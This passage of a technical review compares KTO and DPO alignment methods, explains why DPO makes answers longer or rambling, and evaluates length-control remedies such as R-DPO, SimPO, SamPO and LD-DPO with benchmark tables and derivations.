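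*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* also suggests why human judges might see a larger benefit from KTO than GPT-4 did. Theorem 4.2 shows that, with a fixed reference point, two reward functions can produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy but different human values for the outputs. KTO can't tell such functions apart either, because it calculates its rewards from the policy's log-ratios, which are the same for both. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect KTO to find the better one.

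### Clicks, praise and complaints

KTO is most useful in practice when feedback doesn't come in pairs. In *ToolRec*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it for the phone maker OPPO's assistant, which suggests follow-up requests that the user can tap. They counted a set of suggestions as good if the user clicked on any of them and bad otherwise. They left DPO out of the comparison because nobody sees two sets of suggestions in exactly the same situation.

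In a live test in April 2026, each model served 5% of the traffic for a week. The click-through rate was 0.3095 for the untrained model, 0.3098 for SFT and 0.3167 for standard KTO, which got about 3.5% more clicks than the untrained model. But the share of suggestions that an AI judge considered relevant fell from 97.1% to 95.6%.

Among people who rarely click, however, standard KTO lowered the rate from 0.0939 to 0.0904. Luo and colleagues argue that a missing click from such a user mostly reflects a lack of interest in clicking. Their version of KTO gives more weight to clicks from inactive users and missing clicks from active ones, and also favors suggestions that operate a phone function. With it, the rate was 0.0945 for inactive users and 0.3198 overall. Such weights are easy to add to KTO because each answer has its own term in the loss.

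Conversations are a harder source of feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to find users' praise and complaints in chat logs, then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models with KTO on the answers that drew this feedback. Vicuna's score on WildBench, a set of demanding questions from real users, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with one set of logs and 24.3 with another. Mistral's score rose from −19.0 to −18.8 and 11.7, respectively. SFT on GPT-4o-mini's own answers to random prompts from the same logs scored much higher, at about 29 for Vicuna and 49 to 56 for Mistral. The comparison favors SFT because it had a stronger model to imitate, but a developer with access to such a model would face the same choice.

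The labels were poor in two ways. GPT-4o-mini sorted user turns into praise, complaints and neither, but agreed with human annotators on only 55% of them. Liu and colleagues also found that some users praised the model for going along with harmful requests. KTO's protection against noise depends on other examples contradicting a wrong label. If such praise is common, the wrong labels are consistent, and KTO learns from them as readily as from any others.

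KTO can also do worse than SFT when the labels reflect whether answers are correct, as in the factual-reasoning experiments of Wang and colleagues. With Qwen3 8B, KTO scored slightly higher than SFT on short questions (35.5% against 34.4% on NQ-Open and 69.3% against 68.2% on SciQ) but lower on LongFact, which tests longer answers (80.7 against 85.0). With a weaker 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, SFT did clearly better on the short questions, scoring 36.1% against KTO's 28.5% on SciQ. The training examples came from Qwen3 8B, so the weaker model may have had more to gain from imitating them. Wang and colleagues did not test DPO.

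KTO is therefore the natural choice when people or programs judge answers one at a time, as with thumbs-up buttons, clicks, and code that passes or fails its tests, especially if one label is much more common than the other. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it for limited or unbalanced feedback on models that write by gradually refining a whole text. If a developer already has reliable pairs, splitting them discards the information about which answer was better and marks some decent answers as bad. KTO may still do better on such data, as it did with Zephyr, so it is worth trying both methods, each with its own learning rate, before choosing one.

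## Why do models trained with DPO write longer answers, and when do they ramble?

Answer length is worth measuring whichever method a developer chooses, because DPO can affect it. A model that has had SFT usually writes longer answers after DPO, often by a fifth and sometimes by much more. Some models also fail to stop when the answer is complete, and continue with repetition or an invented conversation. Label bias explains much of the increase in length, but it doesn't explain the failure to stop.

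### How much longer the answers get

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) made the first detailed measurements of how DPO affects answer length, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B on two datasets in which people had only slightly favored longer answers. The chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogues, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Park and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and lower values produced longer answers.

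Most of the increase in length came early. In a two-epoch run on the dialogues with $\beta$ at 0.1, the answers grew to almost twice the length of the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about the same point. Further training steadily increased the length and the KL divergence, but not the win rate.

Later measurements on other models show smaller proportional growth. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained six models for one epoch on UltraFeedback with $\beta$ at 0.1. Three were base models that they had first trained with SFT, and three were chat models that their publishers had already tuned. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, used MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 people, and averaged three runs for each model.

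| Model | Study | Tokens before DPO | Tokens after DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base + SFT | Liu and colleagues | 220 | 266 | +21% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Liu and colleagues | 452 | 487 | +8% |
| Llama 3 8B, base + SFT | Liu and colleagues | 167 | 235 | +41% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Liu and colleagues | 326 | 393 | +21% |
| Qwen2 7B, base + SFT | Liu and colleagues | 173 | 204 | +18% |
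| Qwen2 7B Instruct | Liu and colleagues | 373 | 437 | +17% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | Ferrara and colleagues | 289 | 385 | +33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Ferrara and colleagues | 310 | 378 | +22% |

The first six rows give answer lengths on AlpacaEval 2. Five of the six models wrote longer answers on both AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. The exception was Qwen2 7B Instruct, whose answers on MT-Bench shrank from 359 tokens to 321.

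The recent figures are closer to those for Pythia in tokens than in percentages. Doubling an 80-token answer adds about 80 tokens, and DPO added 96 and 68 tokens to the answers of the two models tested in 2026. A similar number of extra tokens is a smaller percentage of a 300-token answer. The datasets and models differ too much to conclude that DPO generally adds about the same number of tokens.

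### Do biased labels explain the growth?

The usual explanation is that labelers favor longer answers. Raheja and Pochhi repeat it in their survey, reasoning that the DPO gradient encourages verbosity if the chosen answers are systematically longer. But a gap of four tokens between the chosen and rejected answers seems too small to make the model's answers 80 tokens longer.

But the KL-penalized objective amplifies small preferences. In the example of disagreeing raters, with $\beta$ at 0.1, a 60% majority was enough to multiply an answer's odds by about 58. Ferrara and colleagues point out that this amplification applies to any feature that labelers favor, even one unrelated to quality.

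To demonstrate the effect, researchers added signatures to answers and simulated annotators who favored certain groups of first names. On pairs that differed only in the name, names from one favored group won about 67% of the time. DPO raised Qwen2.5 0.5B's probability of choosing a name in that group from 52% to 99%.

A similar calculation works for length. Suppose labelers value each extra token by a small amount $a$, and write $s^2$ for the variance of answer lengths. If the lengths of the two answers in a pair are unrelated, the chosen answers will be about $as^2$ tokens longer than the rejected ones on average. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(a|y|/\beta)$, where $|y|$ is its length, and then rescales. This raises the average length by about $as^2/\beta$, so

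$$\text{growth in length}\approx\frac{\text{average chosen length}-\text{average rejected length}}{\beta}$$

For Anthropic's dialogues, with a gap of 3.9 tokens, this gives 8 extra tokens at $\beta=0.5$, 39 at 0.1 and 78 at 0.05. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the reference model's answers resemble those in the data and that $a/\beta$ is small. Real answer lengths also have a long upper tail, which makes the growth larger. Even so, a four-token gap is enough to explain most of the effect, and the formula correctly predicts longer answers at lower $\beta$.

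MultiPref can be used to test how far labels alone explain the growth in length. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, people chose the longer one about 73% of the time. They chose an answer with markdown formatting over one without it about as often. If amplification depended only on the labels, DPO should have strongly increased both length and markdown use. It added 96 tokens to Qwen2.5 0.5B's answers but raised the share with markdown only from 58% to 62%, a change smaller than the uncertainty of about 5 percentage points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share barely changed.

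Longer answers tend to contain more markdown, so answers with markdown may have been preferred partly for their length. Ferrara and colleagues adjusted the markdown rate for answer length, which would remove any increase that came only from writing more. But they didn't separate the preference for markdown from the preference for length in the labels, so their comparison doesn't establish whether DPO amplifies length more than other traits.

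Longer answers are sometimes better, so it is unclear how much of the preference for length is a bias. When Ferrara and colleagues changed the loss to attribute part of each preference judgment to length, answers grew about half as much. The remaining growth could reflect useful detail or an incomplete correction.

### Does the implicit reward favor long answers?

Park and colleagues propose a different cause. They found little or no correlation between length and implicit reward for the answers in the training data. For answers that the trained models wrote themselves, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the reward across several models, including some trained with a length penalty. They conclude that DPO's implicit reward becomes biased toward length on text unlike the training data, much as a separate reward model can.

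This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of it would appear even if nothing in training favored length. When a policy writes its own answer, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. These log-ratios add up, so longer answers tend to have higher implicit rewards. Ferrara and colleagues measured an average log-ratio of 0.033 per token in Qwen2.5 0.5B's own answers after DPO. At that rate, with $\beta=0.1$, the implicit reward is 0.66 for a 200-token answer and 1.32 for a 400-token one.

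Answers from another source don't have this property, because their log-ratios can be negative on average. This would help explain why the correlation was weak on the training data, and would also explain why the models with a length penalty still showed the correlation on their own answers.

The proposed cause also differs from reward exploitation in RLHF. In PPO, the reward model scores the policy's new answers, so its errors can directly change the policy. DPO never computes the implicit reward of newly sampled answers during training. A high implicit reward for a long sampled answer is therefore a result of training, so it can't explain why the policy learned to write longer answers.

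In the Pythia experiments, models trained with low $\beta$ and a length penalty wrote answers about as long as those of models trained with $\beta$ at 0.5, yet had moved further from the reference model, as measured by KL divergence. A high KL divergence therefore doesn't always lead to longer answers.

### Does summing over tokens favor length?

DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in an answer. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the loss inherently sensitive to length, whatever the labels. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers and find

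$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right|=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}$$

A long answer usually has a much lower probability than a short one, so the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to its probability is much larger. This suggests that DPO mainly makes long chosen answers more likely and long rejected answers less likely. When the rejected answer is the longer one, DPO does little to make the short chosen answer more likely, so the overall effect is longer output.

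The formula is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because training changes the model's parameters rather than the probabilities directly. Suppose the chosen answer has a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110. The derivative for the chosen answer is then about 22,000 times larger, but its probability is 22,000 times smaller, so a parameter change that raises both log-probabilities equally changes its probability 22,000 times less. These two factors cancel, and the loss pushes the two log-probabilities equally hard in opposite directions, as the gradient formula for DPO shows.

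Suppose DPO compares a ten-sentence answer with a five-sentence one. The longer answer continues at nine points where it could have stopped, and the shorter one at four. If the longer answer is chosen, DPO reinforces continuing nine times and discourages it four times. Each answer stops once, so the pushes on stopping roughly cancel, and the model learns to continue more often. If the longer answer is rejected, the effect reverses. By this reasoning, summing over tokens strengthens a length preference already in the labels but doesn't create one.

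An experiment on Llama 3 8B Instruct complicates this account. Liu and colleagues reduced the influence of the extra tokens in the longer answer of a pair. When they did this only for pairs where the chosen answer was longer, the average length on AlpacaEval 2 fell from DPO's 393 tokens to 352, as expected. When they did it only for pairs where the rejected answer was longer, the average fell to 351. If training on long rejected answers simply made the model stop earlier, reducing the influence of their extra tokens should have made its answers longer.

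Standard DPO may teach a model not to end an answer that is already long. The extra part of a long rejected answer includes its ending, so DPO makes stopping at that point less likely. No one has tested this explanation directly, and the figures come from one model.

### When the model does not stop

A model ends an answer by producing a special end marker. If it has a 20% chance of doing so after each sentence, it writes five sentences on average. At 10% it writes ten, and at 1% it writes a hundred. A moderate drop in this probability therefore makes answers longer, and after a large drop the model hardly ever stops.

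Ethayarajh and colleagues found that when they applied DPO to Llama models without first doing SFT, the models gave much longer answers, rambled, and invented entire conversations. When they used KTO instead, also without SFT, the average answer length stayed roughly constant.

Pretraining explains what form the rambling takes. A base model has learned to continue documents, and in a transcript, the likely continuation after an assistant's reply is another question from the user. SFT counters this by training the model on thousands of replies that end with the end marker, raising the marker's probability each time. It also teaches the model that its part of the conversation is a single reply.

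DPO on its own gives a much weaker training signal for ending a reply. The chosen and rejected answers both finish with the end marker. The loss raises the marker's probability after the chosen answer and lowers it after the rejected one, and since the two contexts are similar, much of the effect cancels. The pair provides little information about what both answers do correctly, so a model that didn't know how to end a reply before DPO may not learn it from the comparison.

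SFT doesn't always prevent rambling. Ethayarajh and colleagues print answers from several versions of Llama 30B to a request for shows similar to *Breaking Bad*. The model trained with SFT and then DPO gave two suggestions with the titles blanked out, then wrote several more user questions and answered them. The answer was so long that they had to cut it for publication. The version trained with SFT and KTO named three shows in two sentences. This is a single prompt, so we can't tell from it how often DPO models ramble after SFT.

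In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to talk with autistic children in Chinese. Each model had SFT on clinical dialogues, then DPO on 912 pairs of very short replies. DPO shifted the probability of the end marker and changed the probabilities of text that the chosen and rejected replies had in common. Both changes were associated with repetition and some unusually long outputs. The chosen replies averaged only 16 characters, so it is unclear whether the same happens in ordinary chat.

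KTO's resistance to rambling remains unexplained. KTO raises the probability of the end marker after good answers and lowers it after bad ones, so the two effects should cancel, as they do in DPO. The difference may come from how the methods weight their mistakes. KTO gives less weight to answers the model gets badly wrong, while DPO keeps giving heavy weight to pairs the model ranks badly wrong, and this may continue until it damages the model's ability to stop.

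Another possible explanation is that KTO changed the models less than DPO did. Both methods used the same learning rate, which is low for KTO. But KTO alone matched SFT followed by KTO on the two larger Llama models, so it must have changed them substantially. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

### Does PPO cause the same growth?

Longer answers were already a known problem with PPO. Park and colleagues cite earlier research in which RLHF made answers significantly longer without necessarily improving them. As with DPO, answers grew by far more than the length difference between chosen and rejected answers in the data.

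We would expect this because DPO and PPO share an objective. A reward model trained on the same labels learns the same preference for length, and PPO amplifies it by the same factor of $1/\beta$ if it reaches the optimum. None of the studies above compares the two methods' answer lengths on the same data and at the same KL divergence, so they don't show which method lengthens answers more.

Models trained with DPO and PPO are more likely to differ in how much they ramble. If a policy starts to invent conversations during PPO training, the reward model can give those answers a low score, whereas DPO's fixed data may contain no examples of this failure. But KTO doesn't sample from the policy during training either, so the lack of sampling can't fully explain why DPO models ramble.

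Recent reinforcement learning often rewards correct answers instead of preferred ones. *R²PO* (2026) reports answer lengths on 100 school mathematics problems for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a value function. Early in training, correct answers averaged 212 tokens, the same as before training, while incorrect ones had grown from 281 to 295. One would expect little growth when the reward doesn't depend on a judge's preference for length. But the sample is small, and the paper also describes an "explosion" in length later in GRPO training, so removing human preferences doesn't guarantee short answers.

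### How judges hide the problem

Many judges reward longer answers, which makes the added length harder to notice from win rates. Park and colleagues cite a comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in the answers. They suspect that this bias explains why DPO often seems to reach its best performance within a few hundred steps. In their own run, a model trained with a length penalty improved steadily for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than the standard DPO model, though its answers were almost half as long.

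GPT-4's preference for longer answers can also count against DPO when the competing answers are wordier. In the DPO paper's comparison with PPO summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 47% of the time, while people preferred them 58% of the time. A prompt that mentioned concision raised GPT-4's figure to 54%. For the SFT model's summaries, the same prompt raised GPT-4's figure only from 27% to 32%, still 11 points below the 43% from people. Length preference is therefore probably only part of the reason GPT-4 and people disagreed.

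A judge can be biased toward longer answers and still rank most models correctly. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models that judge spoken answers, using pairs that people had rated as ties, and all the judges favored the longer answer. GPT-4o-Audio's overall ranking of models still had a correlation above 0.9 with the reference ranking, because only about 20% of the pairs were ties and the bias didn't favor particular models. Length bias is more likely to distort a comparison between a DPO model and its own SFT version, because the two are often close in quality and the DPO model consistently writes more.

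*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes research that attributes the higher win rates of longer answers mainly to the extra information they contain. A judge that rewards information isn't necessarily making a mistake, but the user may not have wanted that much of it.

Reward models used as judges can show similar biases. Ferrara and colleagues scored answers from several methods with a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model from 2025 or later. On Llama 3.1 8B, the scores followed answer length almost exactly. The SFT model scored 4.9 with 310-token answers, DPO scored 6.5 with 378, and another method scored 6.7 with 383. Part of DPO's apparent improvement may therefore come from length. The pattern was weaker on Qwen2.5 0.5B, where the method with the longest answers (421 tokens) scored slightly below DPO.

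Newer reward models don't always score longer answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on GSM8K problems, using a language model to rewrite solutions at two to three times their original length. The table shows how often each reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, for concise and verbose correct answers.

| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose |
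|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest design, did much better when the correct answer was verbose, while the other four reward models did better when it was concise. The test used mathematics problems with definite answers, where padding adds little, so the same models may still favor longer answers in open-ended chat.

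## What shortens the answers, and does quality survive?

Raising $\beta$ is the simplest way to shorten DPO's answers, but it also limits everything else the policy learns from the labels. Since 2024, researchers have proposed remedies that target only length. These remedies penalize length directly, divide each answer's score by its length, reduce the influence of a longer answer's extra tokens, or change the mix of training pairs.

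### A penalty for each token

Park and colleagues proposed length-regularized DPO (R-DPO), which subtracts a fixed amount $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\alpha|y|\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The optimal policy has the same form as in DPO, with $r-\alpha|y|$ in place of $r$. Solving for the original reward gives

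$$r(x,y)=\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y)+\alpha|y|+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The partition function cancels between the two answers in a pair, but the length terms remain unless the answers are equally long. With $m$ for the DPO margin, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(m+\alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

The length term has a plus sign, even though this adds to the score of a long chosen answer, because the labels reflect the original reward, including any value that labelers place on length. The term accounts for part of their preference, so the policy only has to account for the rest. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and 73% of labelers prefer the longer of two answers, which has 100 extra tokens. The log-odds of their preference and the length term are both 1, so the best margin is 0 and the policy has nothing to learn from the pair. If 73% preferred the shorter answer instead,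 the best margin would be 2.

The penalty changes the weights from the first training step, when $m$ is zero for every pair.

| Chosen answer | Length term | Starting loss | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens longer | +1 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Same length | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 100 tokens shorter | −1 | 1.313 | 0.73 |

Park and colleagues tested R-DPO on the same Anthropic dialogues and Reddit summaries as standard DPO. At the same $\beta$, the penalty made answers much shorter. The win rate rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. In the better-known comparison, R-DPO with a low $\beta$ produced answers as long as those of standard DPO at $\beta=0.5$, and its win rates were nearly 20% higher on the dialogues and nearly 15% higher on the summaries. The penalty therefore lets developers use a low $\beta$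 without the usual growth in length, but it doesn't raise the win rate on its own.

The paper reports its settings inconsistently. For the summaries, it gives $\alpha$ as 0.05 in one place and as 0.2 and 0.5 in another. For the dialogues, it gives 0.005 and 0.01, but 0.1 for a two-epoch run. It also lists $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 but reports a run with $\beta$ at 0.01, which is probably a misprint for 0.1. The smaller $\alpha$ values are more plausible, because with $\alpha$ at 0.5, a pair would start with a weight of 0.001 if the chosen summary were 14 tokens longer than the rejected one, a common difference in that dataset.

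The earlier formula for growth in length gives a rough estimate of the $\alpha$ needed. Answer lengths in Anthropic's dialogues have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens, and the chosen answers are on average 3.9 tokens longer than the rejected ones. This implies that labelers valued each extra token at about 0.0007, so an $\alpha$ of that size should cancel their preference for length. Yet with $\alpha$ at 0.01, 14 times that size, the answers were still slightly longer than the SFT model's. Either the labels aren't the only cause of the growth, or training stops far from the optimum that the formula describes.

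### Dividing by length

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed a method that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and uses no reference model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

The target margin $\gamma$ is how much the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected one's. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5.

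Suppose a 200-token chosen answer has a log-probability of −120 and a 100-token rejected answer has a log-probability of −110. The chosen answer is less likely as a whole, but its average log-probability per token is higher, at −0.6 compared with −1.1. With $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1, the scores are −1.2 and −2.2. The difference between them equals the target, $\gamma$, so the loss is 0.693 and the weight is 0.5.

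Dividing by length also changes how strongly each token affects the policy. In the earlier example, where a ten-sentence answer was chosen over a five-sentence one, the totals for and against continuing were 9 and 4. Dividing each total by the number of sentences in its answer gives 0.9 and 0.8, which nearly cancel, leaving a small push towards longer answers.

Removing length normalization from SimPO led to long, repetitive output. On the base version of Mistral 7B after SFT, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%. Setting $\gamma$ to zero instead lowered it to 16.8%. But SimPO's answers weren't generally shorter than DPO's. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, they averaged 1,825 characters, compared with 1,837 for DPO and 1,899 before preference training.

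Length-normalized DPO divides by length but keeps the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

The margin in length-normalized DPO starts at zero for every pair, as in standard DPO. *Tulu 3* describes trials of DPO, SimPO and length-normalized DPO on UltraFeedback, starting from an early Tülu 3 checkpoint. Only length-normalized DPO improved on that checkpoint overall, so the developers tuned it further and used it for the released models. They chose it for its benchmark scores, which are weak evidence about answer length.

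Length-normalized DPO was still in use in late 2025, when Ettinger and colleagues used it for Olmo 3 with sequences of up to 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. At those lengths, the standard loss would be very sensitive to small changes in token probabilities. Making each token of an 8,000-token answer 0.1% more likely adds 8 to its log-ratio, which raises the implicit reward by 0.8 at a $\beta$ of 0.1. With normalization and a $\beta$ of 5, the same change raises it by 0.005. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applies the normalized loss to eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The standard DPO loss isn't length-normalized, although the paper describes DPO as inherently so.

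Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a close variant of this normalization in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*. They divided each log-ratio by its answer's length, then multiplied both by the average length of the pair. On Tülu 2 13B, this shortened answers from 372 tokens with DPO to 283, while the length-controlled win rate fell only from 15.0% to 14.5%.

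### Reducing the influence of extra tokens

Another option is to change how much the tokens of the longer answer count. Liu and colleagues proposed length-desensitized DPO (LD-DPO), which splits the longer answer at the point where the shorter one ends. Write $k$ for the length of the shorter answer and $\rho$ for a factor between 0 and 1. LD-DPO replaces an answer's log-probability with

$$\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t\le k}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\rho\sum_{t>k}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

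A $\rho$ of 1 gives standard DPO, and a $\rho$ of 0 ignores everything beyond the length of the shorter answer.

SamPO, the method that Lu and colleagues recommend, uses the same number of tokens from both answers. It draws $k$ tokens at random from the longer answer and adds up only their log-ratios. With $S_w$ and $S_l$ for the sampled positions, the margin is

$$\beta\sum_{t\in S_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}-\beta\sum_{t\in S_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})},\qquad |S_w|=|S_l|=k$$

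Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens, the rejected answer has 100, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in the chosen answer by 0.05. The chosen answer's log-ratio is then 10 in DPO, 7.5 in LD-DPO with $\rho = 0.5$, and 5 in SamPO.

Averaged over many draws, SamPO's margin equals the difference between the two answers' average log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$ and the length of the shorter answer. The averaging variant of Lu and colleagues is similar but multiplies by the average length instead. SamPO scored higher than this variant on Tülu 2 13B, with a length-controlled win rate of 17.6%, though its answers were longer, at 339 tokens. Lu and colleagues say that averaging removes useful variation between tokens, but SamPO's smaller multiplier, its random sampling or chance could also explain the gap.

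LD-DPO shortens answers more than SamPO does, possibly because it reduces the influence of the last part of the longer answer, where the model either continues or stops. SamPO reduces the influence of the whole answer evenly.

### Changing the pairs

The growth formula predicts no growth if the chosen and rejected answers have the same average length. A developer could therefore try to prevent growth without changing the loss, either by dropping pairs until the averages match or by keeping only pairs with answers of similar length. Both methods discard some useful data, whereas R-DPO keeps every pair and changes its weight.

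Lu and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B on two unbalanced selections from UltraFeedback, each with 27,000 pairs. The chosen answer was always the longer one in the first selection and the shorter one in the second. They then averaged each model's scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and following instructions.

| Training pairs | DPO average | SamPO average | DPO on IFEval | SamPO on IFEval |
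|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer longer | 51.0 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 38.0 |
| Chosen answer shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 | 6.0 | 33.9 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 52.0 | 52.8 | 43.8 | 44.1 |

Before training, the model averaged 49.7 and scored 37.2 on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions. It lost almost all of that skill after DPO training in which every pair favored the shorter answer, probably because stopping early is an easy way to satisfy all those pairs at once. Neither selection of pairs was balanced, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of balancing, but it does show that overcorrecting can do harm.

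The source of the training answers may also matter. Meng and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct itself and used a small ranking model to pick the best and worst. DPO on these pairs made the model's answers slightly shorter. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, DPO on UltraFeedback's original answers made the same model's answers 21% longer. But Lu and colleagues also used the original answers and found no increase in length, so the source can't be the whole explanation.

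### Length-controlled results

Liu and colleagues compared four of the remedies with DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Each cell gives the average number of tokens, followed by the length-controlled win rate in percent.

| Model | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base + SFT | 266 / 6.7 | 198 / 7.6 | 246 / 7.3 | 259 / 8.8 | 208 / 10.4 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 487 / 25.5 | 461 / 26.3 | 471 / 26.4 | 484 / 26.1 | 449 / 28.2 |
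| Llama 3 8B, base + SFT | 235 / 12.6 | 155 / 12.2 | 194 / 10.0 | 200 / 14.6 | 144 / 16.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 393 / 40.2 | 318 / 41.1 | 374 / 39.1 | 368 / 40.8 | 308 / 44.0 |
| Qwen2 7B, base + SFT | 204 / 10.2 | 168 / 8.8 | 181 / 12.1 | 187 / 10.9 | 155 / 12.1 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 437 / 35.6 | 365 / 38.9 | 430 / 35.1 | 399 / 37.1 | 356 / 40.9 |

Every remedy shortened the answers of every model. LD-DPO shortened them by 10% to 40% according to the abstract, but by 8% to 39% according to the table. It had the highest length-controlled win rate for every model, although its lead over SimPO on the base version of Qwen2 was less than 0.1 points. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 40% has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

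The comparison favors LD-DPO because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $\rho$ but list only one setting for each competing method. They set $\alpha$ to 0.05 for R-DPO, which means that a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a weight of 0.007 and barely affects training. This may explain why R-DPO made five of the six models write shorter answers than they had before preference training.

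Lu and colleagues tested three of the remedies on two models. The table again gives token counts and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, along with scores on the GSM8K word problems.

| Method | Tülu 2 13B | Tülu 2 13B on GSM8K | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 262 / 10.0 | 40.6 | 421 / 22.9 | 75.1 |
| DPO | 372 / 15.0 | 43.4 | 422 / 23.2 | 75.6 |
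| R-DPO | 250 / 13.4 | 40.7 | 377 / 27.4 | 76.1 |
| SimPO | 336 / 7.8 | 29.6 | 375 / 31.3 | 75.1 |
| SamPO | 339 / 17.6 | 41.6 | 375 / 32.0 | 76.6 |

The two studies report very different lengths and win rates for the same untrained Llama model, so their figures aren't directly comparable. SamPO improved on DPO's length-controlled win rate in all eight trials, by 0.6 to 8.8 points, while R-DPO improved on it in five. Meng and colleagues, who tuned every method, found that R-DPO scored between 0.6 points below DPO and 2.3 points above it. SimPO led their comparison in all four settings, but its results in the two tables above are erratic.

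### Does a penalty remove useful detail?

None of these methods can distinguish padding from necessary explanation. If labelers prefer a longer answer because it includes a step the shorter one omits, R-DPO attributes part of that preference to length, as it would for padding.

Results for LD-DPO suggest that moderate shortening preserves quality but further shortening reduces it. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, answer length fell sharply as $\rho$ decreased from 1 to 0.5, and only slightly below that. Scores on both AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench peaked at 0.5. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline below 0.5 to the loss of useful information in the longer answers. The best value ranged from 0.3 for Llama 2 13B Chat to 0.6 for Qwen2 7B Instruct, so developers need to tune $\rho$ for each model.

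MT-Bench scores aren't corrected for length, which may count against concise answers. R-DPO scored below DPO on five of the six models, while LD-DPO scored above DPO on all six. On the base version of Llama 2 13B, R-DPO's answers averaged 150 tokens and scored 5.45 out of 10, while LD-DPO's averaged 154 tokens and scored 5.83. That gap must come from something other than length, such as the content of the answers.

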